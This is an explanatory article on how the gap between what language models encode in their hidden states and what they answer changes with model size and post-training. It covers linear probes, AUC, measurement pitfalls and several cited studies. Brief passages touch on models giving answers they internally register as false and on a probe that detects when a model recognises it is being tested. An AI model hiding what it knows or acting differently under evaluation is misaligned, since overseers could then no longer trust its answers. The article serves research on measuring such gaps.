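# How the gap between what language models encode and what they say changes with scale and post-training

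## What is compared: the knowledge a model encodes and the answers it gives

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To produce an answer, it computes a long series of numbers, and a researcher who has the model's files can record those numbers and test what information they carry. Since 2022, several research groups have found that a simple classifier using only these internal numbers often separates true from false better than the model's own answers do.

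The gap is how much a score computed from a model's internals exceeds the same kind of score computed from its answers. A large gap suggests that the model stores facts that its answers don't express, and that better training or better questions might recover. Measuring the gap also matters for safety, because a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that people cannot detect, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) warned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Developers mostly improve models by making them larger and by training them further after the first long pass over text, and either could widen or narrow the gap.

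### How a hidden state becomes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, which each have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

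After the last layer, the model uses the final hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. A low temperature setting makes sampling favour the likely tokens, and a high one spreads the chances more evenly (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

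This procedure can produce a statement that the model could recognise as false. Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons. First, the model generates one token at a time and cannot change earlier ones. In their example, a model placed the town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of" and then completed the sentence with "Niger". The town is in Morocco, which is not a republic, so no correct ending was possible after those words. Second, a fact may have many correct wordings that split the probability among them, so that a single wrong wording is the most probable. Third, sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token.

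### Linear probes, AUC and the early findings

Researchers usually read hidden states with a linear probe. To build one, they give the model statements labeled true or false and record its hidden state at a chosen layer for each statement. They then fit one weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe computes p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The researchers test the probe on statements they did not use to fit it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind, with some extra processing steps, that classified clear truths and lies with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

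Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on where the cut-off between "true" and "false" is placed. It is the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed. A high AUC for a probe means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The model may still not use that information when it answers, and the probe may have picked up some other property that correlates with truth, so probe studies need controls. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that a badly placed cut-off between YES and NO can produce much of an apparent gap, so the answers need controls too.

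In the early work, Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without using any labels. It averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correction for a bias towards one option. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states to classify statements as true or false, and it was 71% to 83% accurate. Asking the model directly, with worked examples in the prompt, gave at most about 56%. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a 40-percentage-point gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions.

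The size of some of these differences is hard to interpret. The 40 points compare a probe's accuracy at labeling finished answers, where guessing scores 50%, with the rate at which the model writes truthful answers, which has no such floor. A more recent test on medical cases has the same problem. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a 53-point gap between a probe's AUC of 98.2% on Qwen 2.5 7B and the 45.1% of hazards that the model's written answers detected. AUC measures only how well scores rank the cases, so a model whose output scores ranked them almost perfectly could still flag fewer than half the hazards if its threshold for flagging was too high. The mismatch may well be real, but its size is unknown until both sides use the same measure.

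### The training stages, and what "scale" means

Developers train a model in stages, and the gap can differ after each one. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence.

The first phase is pretraining, in which the model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, to improve its prediction of the next token. Two shorter phases follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen abilities such as mathematics and code, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

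Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early case, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, according to Barolo; later systems often use millions.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, adjusts the model from the comparisons without a reward model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* points out that nothing in such training directly supervises the model's internal states. The training targets the responses people see, which is one reason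 to suspect that answers and internal states might diverge at this stage.

In reinforcement learning (RL) on correct answers, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as math or programming tasks, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that RL reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs.

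Not every model goes through all of these stages. According to the same guide, developers often skip preference training before RL on checkable tasks, and one variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL. Model names can also mislead. Olmo 3 Instruct has been through preference training and RL as well as instruction tuning, so comparing it with the base model measures the combined effect of all three. Separating their effects requires the checkpoints between stages, which few developers publish. Instella-MoE is a recent exception, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order of stages.

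Scale usually means the number of parameters, but it can also mean training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so small and large models normally differ in compute as well. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training the larger one took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, with about 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on later stages. The parameter count can also be ambiguous. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

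### Knowledge as the ordering of pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition that puts the internal and the external side on the same scale. They start from a fact with a single right answer, such as the capital of a country, and collect many plausible answers to a question about it. Some are correct, perhaps in different wordings, and the others are wrong. Any method that gives each answer a number can then serve as a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is

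K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) ÷ (all correct–incorrect pairs).

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with two correct and three incorrect answers. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Sydney | no | 0.70 | 0.50 |
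| Melbourne | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perth | no | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six correct-incorrect pairs. The internal score ranks the correct answer higher in five of them, all except "Canberra, ACT" against "Sydney", so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The external score does so in three, so K is 0.50. The gap is 0.33, or 67% of the external value. Greedy decoding would probably give "Sydney", but a single answer is little evidence of how the model ranks the others.

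Gekhman and colleagues take their internal score from a linear probe that receives the model's hidden state for a question together with a candidate answer. They compare it with three external scores: the probability that the model produces the answer when asked the question, that probability corrected for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model says yes when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. They speak of hidden knowledge only if the internal score beats the best of the three by a statistically significant margin. This test is demanding, but an untried external score might do better still and shrink the gap, and a better probe could widen it.

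One example from their data shows how much the choice of score matters. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus; BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. There were two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The plain probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the length-corrected probability in two, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

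K is close to an AUC computed separately for each question, whereas the usual AUC pools answers from all questions. A score that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones could have a high pooled AUC, because correct answers are more common among easy questions, but it would be useless for choosing between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia.

### How large the gap was in three models

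The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. After filtering, about 1,700 questions remained for each model. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the true answer if it was not among them. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct, and a human check found it more than 99% accurate.

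They fitted the probe on separate questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They used only these questions because a probe fitted on a mixture of known and unknown facts might learn to detect whether the model knows the subject at all, rather than whether an answer is right.

The probe beat every external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms when measured with the probe than with the best external score. The difference varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. If the average weights the three models equally, the figure for Mistral would be about 49%.

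Llama's gap is small in good part because the comparison included P(True). The probe's lead over the two scores based on producing the answer was considerably larger. Llama was therefore much better at judging an answer it was shown than at producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. A study without P(True) would have reported far more hidden knowledge.

Ordinary sampling missed some of the knowledge the model encoded. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. This share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the true answer a probability below 1%. RL on correct answers could not reward these answers directly, because they do not appear among the model's attempts. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions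 correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had been added to the candidates wherever it was missing.

For questions about size and training, the spread between models matters more than the average. Gemma's gap was four times Llama's, although the two models are nearly the same size and both are instruction-tuned. Gemma's extra billion parameters can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Gekhman and colleagues suggest differences in training data, methods or architecture as likely causes but did not test them. Until someone does, it is unsafe to infer an effect of size by comparing small models from one family with large models from another, or an effect of post-training by comparing one developer's base model with another's instruction-tuned model.

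### Two ways for a gap to close

Even within one family, the gap can shrink either because the external score improves or because the internal score gets worse. Suppose further training removes the gap in the Canberra example. The external score may now order five pairs correctly instead of three, matching the internal score, which means the answers have improved. Or the internal score may have fallen from five correctly ordered pairs to three while the external score stayed at three, which means the answers are no better than before.

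A fall in the internal score may mean that training damaged the stored fact, or that the fact remains in a form the probe no longer detects. The gap is a single difference, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. Finding out what changed requires separate internal and external scores from before and after training. *Inside-Out* measures each model at only one size and one stage of training, so it does not show whether scale or post-training closes the gap, or how.

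## Choosing a measure that means the same in every model

A comparison of two models works only if the internal and external scores measure the same thing in both. The result depends on where in the output the researcher reads the answer and how they calculate the gap between the two scores. A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

### Where to read the answer

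There are four ways to measure how a model handles a yes-or-no question. A probe reads a hidden state. The logit margin is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. Forced choice counts the answer as YES if that margin is positive and NO if it is negative. In free generation, the model writes unrestricted text and the researcher looks for a YES or NO in it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli measured all four in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave models premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit made each of the others invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time.

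| Where the answer is read | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.964 | 89.8% |
| Logit margin, with a fitted cut-off | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| Forced choice | – | 50.0% |
| Free generation | – | 50.0% |

The probe is 40 points more accurate than the model's answers but only 9 points more accurate than the margin. The margins were mostly in the right order, with valid conclusions above invalid ones, but all of them were above the cut-off of zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Correcting this required only a new cut-off, which the team fitted on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested on the remaining one. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to the cut-off, largely preserved the order, and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge in this model was therefore already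 in its output scores.

The margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, and the model's output layer fixes the weights. A probe has its own weights and can use any layer, so it may find information that the margin misses. This happened in a second task, in which the same small model judged whether an ant moving on a grid ended at a stated position. On short paths the probe's AUC was 0.70 and the margin's was 0.59, so no cut-off on the margin could have recovered everything the probe found. On longer paths the AUCs were 0.58 and 0.54, so even the probe found little.

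Comparing the levels therefore helps locate the failure. If the margin ranks items well but the answers are at chance, the cut-off is wrong. If the probe ranks them well and the margin does not, the information isn't reaching the output in usable form. If both rank them badly, the model probably either hasn't computed the answer or encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The wording of the prompt also moves the margins relative to the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the cut-off (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC changed much less. Two models that receive the same prompt can therefore differ in accuracy because the prompt suits one of them better. The margin's AUC is a safer measure, but the prompt can affect it too. When the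 answer labels were arbitrary letters instead of words, Qwen3-4B's margin AUC fell to 0.03 under one option order, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed and changing the cut-off could not correct it.

Free generation also has problems as a measure. Qwen3-8B was 94.3% accurate by forced choice but 84.8% accurate in free text, largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Writing out its reasoning before answering raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any cut-off on its original margins could achieve. A probe applied before the reasoning and an answer given after it measure different computations.

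### Matching the probe to the question

Multiple-choice tests need the same care. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained probes that choose among the same options as the model. On a four-option question, the probe scores each option, so guessing earns 25% for both the probe and the model. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions without options and had another model judge its written answers.

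| Test | Options | Probe | Model picks an option | Model writes freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 50.3% | 47.8% | 91.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4 | 80.1% | 58.8% | 41.7% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 3 | 92.5% | 83.2% | 89.7% |

On GSM8K the matched comparison gives a gap of 2.5 points. Compared with free writing, the probe would seem 41 points worse than the model's answers, because writing lets the model work through the steps of a calculation. On TruthfulQA the comparison with free writing instead widens the gap from 21 points to 38, as the model has to come up with a true statement rather than recognise one. A study that used multiple-choice questions for its small model and open-ended ones for its large model could therefore produce almost any trend.

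The probe and the model can choose different answers even when the gap in their accuracy is small. Park and colleagues found that the two picked the same option on only 60% of GSM8K questions, although their accuracy differed by just 2.5 points. On BBQ-Religion, a similar test about religion, the gap was 0.7 points and the two agreed on 98.5% of questions.

### Absolute, relative and error-share gaps

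Even with matched scores, we can express the difference in several ways. Below, P is the probe's accuracy and A is the accuracy of the model's answers. The figures are invented.

| | Small model | Large model | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, P | 0.80 | 0.95 | rises |
| Answer accuracy, A | 0.40 | 0.60 | rises |
| Absolute gap, P − A | 0.40 | 0.35 | shrinks |
| Gap relative to answer accuracy, (P − A) ÷ A | 100% | 58% | shrinks |
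| Gap as a share of the model's errors, (P − A) ÷ (1 − A) | 67% | 88% | grows |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The absolute gap is the number of extra questions, out of every 100, that the probe gets right. The relative gap divides that gain by the number the model already gets right. The 40% average that Gekhman and colleagues reported is a relative gap, calculated from K instead of accuracy. The error share divides the gain by the number the model gets wrong. Because the gain is a net figure, an error share of 88% doesn't mean that the probe corrects 88% of the errors. For example, the large model's probe might correct 37 of the 40 wrong answers but get wrong 2 of the 60 questions the model got right, for a net gain of 35.

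The absolute gap can't exceed 1 − A, because no probe can be more than 100% accurate. That limit is 0.60 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one, and the large model's gap is much closer to its limit. The limit falls as answers improve, so the absolute gap must eventually shrink, whatever happens inside the model.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the generation-verification gap by having base models score their own answers and calculating how much accuracy rose when only the highest-scoring ones were kept. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so the paper also divided each gain by the largest gain possible for that model. With one scoring method, in which the model wrote out its reasoning first, this adjusted gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

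The relative gap has the opposite weakness, because it becomes very large when answers are rarely right. If the answers are 2% accurate and the probe is 6% accurate, the relative gap is 200%. On a yes-or-no test with answers at chance, it can't exceed 100%, so relative gaps from tests with different guessing rates are not comparable.

The choice of measure also matters with real data. Park and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 on four-option TruthfulQA questions, and the gaps below are calculated from their accuracies.

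| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| Answer accuracy | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| Absolute gap | 22.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Relative gap | 39% | 20% |
| Error share | 51% | 50% |

From the smaller model to the larger, the relative gap halves, the absolute gap falls by about a third, and the error share hardly changes. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but the probe's net gain still equals half of them. The same results could therefore be reported as "the gap halves" or "the gap stays the same", depending on the measure. Two models and one test can't establish a trend with size.

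These measures can disagree only if both scores move in the same direction. All three gaps shrink if answers improve while the probe's accuracy stays level or falls, and all three grow if the probe improves and the answers don't. Larger models often do better on both, so disagreement is a particular risk when comparing models of different sizes.

Public-health researchers have a similar problem when they compare rates, such as vaccination rates, between better-off and worse-off groups. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on maternal, newborn and child health, describes cases where absolute inequality rises while relative inequality falls, and treats the two measures as complementary. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* adds that both measures depend on the overall rate, and that small absolute differences are almost inevitable when that rate is very low or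 very high.

No formula fully removes the difficulty. *Discourse on measurement* (2025) gives an example from human memory. Recall rates rise with memory strength, but not necessarily in a straight line, so equal losses of strength can appear as unequal losses of recall. Accuracy may be related just as unevenly to what a model encodes. If both scores rise and the gap measures disagree, the data don't show whether "the gap" grew, and a report should instead say that both scores rose and by how much.

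### What a probe may be detecting instead

The probe's score, which we have used so far to measure what the model encodes, may instead reflect the length and format of the text, since these can predict correctness on their own.

Villuri and colleagues checked this by asking models to write conclusions themselves. They trained one classifier on hidden states and another on ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Two strong language models judged which answers were correct. For a 4B model, the classifier using visible features reached an AUC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the one using hidden states. Combining both kinds of input did not improve on the visible features alone. The visible features worked well because these models tended to fail by writing fragments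 and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot from the text.

The team had first labeled answers as correct if they contained the right keywords. With those labels, the visible features and the probe scored about the same, at 0.870 and 0.856. But whether an answer contains a keyword depends partly on its length and form, so a probe that detects length and form will predict the label. The hidden states then seem to contain a signal about correctness, but the labeling produced it. This false signal persisted when the researchers tested the probe on new kinds of problem, a check that usually exposes such signals. Under the judges' strict standard, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

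A probe's AUC can differ between two models even if both encode the same facts. A weak model may fail in ways that are visible in the text, which the probe can detect, while a stronger one writes complete, fluent errors. The AUC would then be lower for the stronger model, so each model needs its own visible-feature baseline.

Visible features don't always explain a probe's success. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) compares probes with readable features as judges of written reasoning in seven models. The probes had an average AUC of 0.75 and the readable features 0.65. To test whether the probes were only making better use of the same information, the researchers tried to reconstruct each probe's score as a weighted sum of the readable features. The reconstruction had an AUC of 0.63, and the part of the score it left unexplained still had an AUC of 0.66. In those models, the probes detected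 something that the weighted sum missed.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe on a model's hidden states, recorded after it had processed a question but before it wrote anything, to predict whether its answer would be correct. In three model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe predicted correctness better than the models' own stated confidence. The probe might detect whether the model has the fact, or only that the question is hard.

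In the test by Villuri and colleagues, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe applied before the model answered. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's code will work. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how each number in the hidden state varies with prompt length and subtracted that part before fitting the probe. This removes only the linear relationship with that one feature.

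### Testing a probe on another model's hidden states

A more general control is to probe a different model. If a probe on Gemma's hidden states predicts whether Llama will answer correctly, the prediction can't draw on Llama's memory. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they compared a probe on its own hidden states with probes on the other models' hidden states for the same questions.

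Across all questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its results little or no better than other models' hidden states did. Only Gemma's were slightly better at predicting its own results on factual questions, and they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' results. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states describe the questions better, not that Gemma has special access to itself. Probes on other models' hidden states do so well partly because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

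The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes. The results now differed by type of task:

- **Factual recall.** A model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead was small. In a later run that included Qwen3-32B, the statistically significant differences were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC, averaged over layers.
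- **Mathematics.** A model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. Difficulty here seems to lie in the problem, where any model of similar ability can detect it.

The factual lead probably overstates how much private information a model's states contain. If Gemma's hidden states carry a signal about Gemma's own success, that signal points the wrong way on the questions where Llama's result is the opposite, which lowers the outside probe's score. The lead is still evidence of model-specific information, because the reversal could not occur without such a signal.

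Much of the rest seems to be familiarity with the topic. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. A probe that reads only the question is therefore a poor way to compare how much models encode, since a larger model may just represent the difficulty of questions better. The K measure avoids this particular problem by ranking several answers to the same question.

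### Confidence, calibration and "deception"

A probe can also outperform a model's answers because its confidence is better calibrated. In an early analysis of this possibility, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the output probabilities of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were about 1 point more accurate on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), 3 to 5 points on science questions (SciQ), and 12 to 21 points on true-or-false claims (CREAK).

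They then sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe is unsure.
- **Deception:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers took the word from earlier studies and did not mean that the model intends to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the answers do well on different groups of questions.

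Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and there the probe was also often confidently wrong. A weighted average of the probe's predictions and the model's answers beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the answers contained some information that the probe lacked.

Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A score is well calibrated if predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The probes met this standard fairly well, but the models' own probabilities did so only on SciQ. The probes also had an unfair advantage because they learned from labeled examples of the task and the models did not. After GPT2-XL was trained on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

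The large CREAK gap is also suspect because both models' answers were close to 50% accurate, as they would be if the cut-off between "true" and "false" were badly placed. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought that better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. Without the margin's AUC, nobody can tell how much of the 12 to 21 points was hidden in the model and how much was lost when the cut-off turned the margin into an answer.

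Park and colleagues cite this analysis as part of the evidence that models often encode the correct answer when they give a wrong one, a stronger claim than most of its data support. Gekhman and colleagues instead point out that a probe that labels single statements may be detecting uncertainty, and that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering a model's confidence scores without changing their order may fix its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for models that forecast news events. In an 8B model trained for forecasting, the probe was better than the model's stated confidence only in calibration, with less than half the average error (0.044 against 0.093) and almost the same AUC (0.756 against 0.758).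 In GLM-4.5-Air the probe also ranked forecasts better, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.691, and it was still ahead after the researchers removed responses that revealed a probability partway through their reasoning. On competition mathematics, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best score that needed no access to the model's internals.

Better calibration therefore accounts for the whole lead in some models and only part of it in others. In a mixed case from *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the model was 74.5% confident and 44.7% accurate, while a probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. The probe was under 6 points more accurate, but it reduced overconfidence from 30 points to about 2. This difference matters in practice because rescaling a model's stated confidence can repair calibration but not ranking. *From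 Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) improved both by training the model to state the probe's estimates.

### Checklist for comparing two models

- Give both models the same questions, and give the probe the same options as the answers it is compared with.
- Try several prompts for each model. Report the probe, the logit margin and the final answers separately, and fit any new cut-off on questions outside the test.
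- Publish the internal and external scores for each model. If both moved in the same direction, calculate the absolute gap, the relative gap and the error share.
- Check the correctness labels by hand, particularly if they come from keyword matching.
- For each model, compare the probe with a classifier that uses only visible features of the question and answer. If the probe reads only the question, compare it with a probe on another model's hidden states too.
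- Report AUC and calibration error separately.
- Fit and select the probes by the same procedure in both models, and state whether the second model got a frozen probe or a refitted one.

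## Comparing model sizes by reading hidden states

The most direct way to measure how model size affects the gap is to train the same kind of probe on models of several sizes and compare each probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. Both tend to improve in larger models, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which improves faster.

### How probe scores change with size

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured what 20 base models encode in their hidden states. The models came from five families, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. One test used pairs of statements that differ only in the detail that makes one true and the other false. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army in the true statement and in the Marine Corps in the false one.

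In the Qwen2.5 family, the probe's AUC rose from 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.944 at 72 billion. Plotted against size, the AUC seems to level off, but that is partly because it can't exceed 1. The error, 1 − AUC, fell steadily from 0.18 to 0.056 and roughly followed a power law:

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22), where N is the number of parameters in billions.

Each doubling of size therefore cut the error by about 14%. In the other families, the error followed the same kind of law but fell at different rates, from about 7% per doubling in Ministral-3 to 24% in Qwen3.5. These figures come from a probe that uses every layer and every token, but a linear probe on a single layer gave the same pattern.

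The measured difference between model sizes also depends on how much data is used to fit the probe. The probe on the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labeled statements to get halfway from guessing to its best score, while the probe on the 72B model needed about 240. Wu and Wei's fitted curves imply that, with 1,000 labels, the AUC would be roughly 0.54 for the smallest model and 0.86 for the largest. With a million labels, the difference shrinks from 0.32 to 0.12. Studies that compare probes with answers often use only a few hundred examples, so they may overstate how much more the large models encode.

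The choice of layer can also make comparisons between model sizes misleading. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looks in the hidden states of 11 models for a signal that a prompt comes from a test. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, a linear probe detected this signal most easily in late layers of the small models and in early layers of the large ones. A study that probed every model at the same relative depth could mistake this shift for a change in how readable the signal is.

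A higher probe score doesn't always mean that the model stores more. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They read the hidden states at the word itself, in a sentence without a question, and at the end of a question about the letter. Probe scores rose reliably with model size at the end of the question but not at the word, and only the later layers contributed to the rise.

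The probe for the word's last letter on Qwen3-0.6B beat a simple baseline by 30.7 points at the word and by 25.7 at the end of the question. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margins were 34.4 and 43.4 points. The larger model may compute more when a question requires it, or it may encode the same information in a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

Results for other properties are mixed. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes for grammar succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets in a model with 14 million parameters and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy for associations stated in the prompt levelled off with model size. Accuracy was close to chance in models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but finished between 65% and 71% in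 all models with 1 billion or more.

### A logic test at three sizes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave their logic test, with its 1,200 conclusions, to three sizes of Qwen3. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives the results at each level:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
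| Margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Forced choice (accuracy) | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with a fitted cut-off (accuracy) | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Free generation (accuracy) | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

Forced choice improves by 42 points between the 0.6B and 4B models, while the probe's AUC rises by only 0.025. The 0.6B model's problem was mainly a misplaced threshold. Even the invalid conclusions had margins above zero, so forced choice always gave YES. The four margins below are invented, but the cut-off of 2.93 is the one the researchers fitted.

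| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with cut-off 0 | Answer with cut-off 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.6 | YES | NO (wrong) |
| Invalid | 2.8 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES (wrong) | NO |

Raising the cut-off from zero to 2.93 classifies both invalid conclusions correctly but misclassifies one valid one. No cut-off can get all four right, because an invalid conclusion (2.8) has a higher margin than a valid one (2.6). The same kind of overlap kept the real model at 81.0%.

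The correction doesn't need labeled examples. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, so that half the answers are YES, also gave 81.0%. But this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, which a user would rarely know.

Moving the cut-off in the 0.6B model would by itself produce 31 points of the 42-point improvement. The remaining 11 or so come from the larger model's better ranking of the conclusions. At 4B and 8B, the margins already fall on both sides of zero, so a new cut-off makes almost no difference.

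### What remains of the probe's advantage

The output scores also became almost as informative as the probe. Villuri and colleagues measured the distance, in standard deviations, between the average valid and invalid conclusions along the direction the model uses to choose between YES and NO. At 0.6B this distance was 1.72, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction. At 4B both distances were 3.74.

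At 8B, the probe still led the margin in AUC by 0.008, which is barely distinguishable from zero (the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.0001). The lead was 0.076 at 0.6B, but it fell much less steeply as a share of the ranking errors left by the margin, from about 67% at 0.6B to 40% at 8B.

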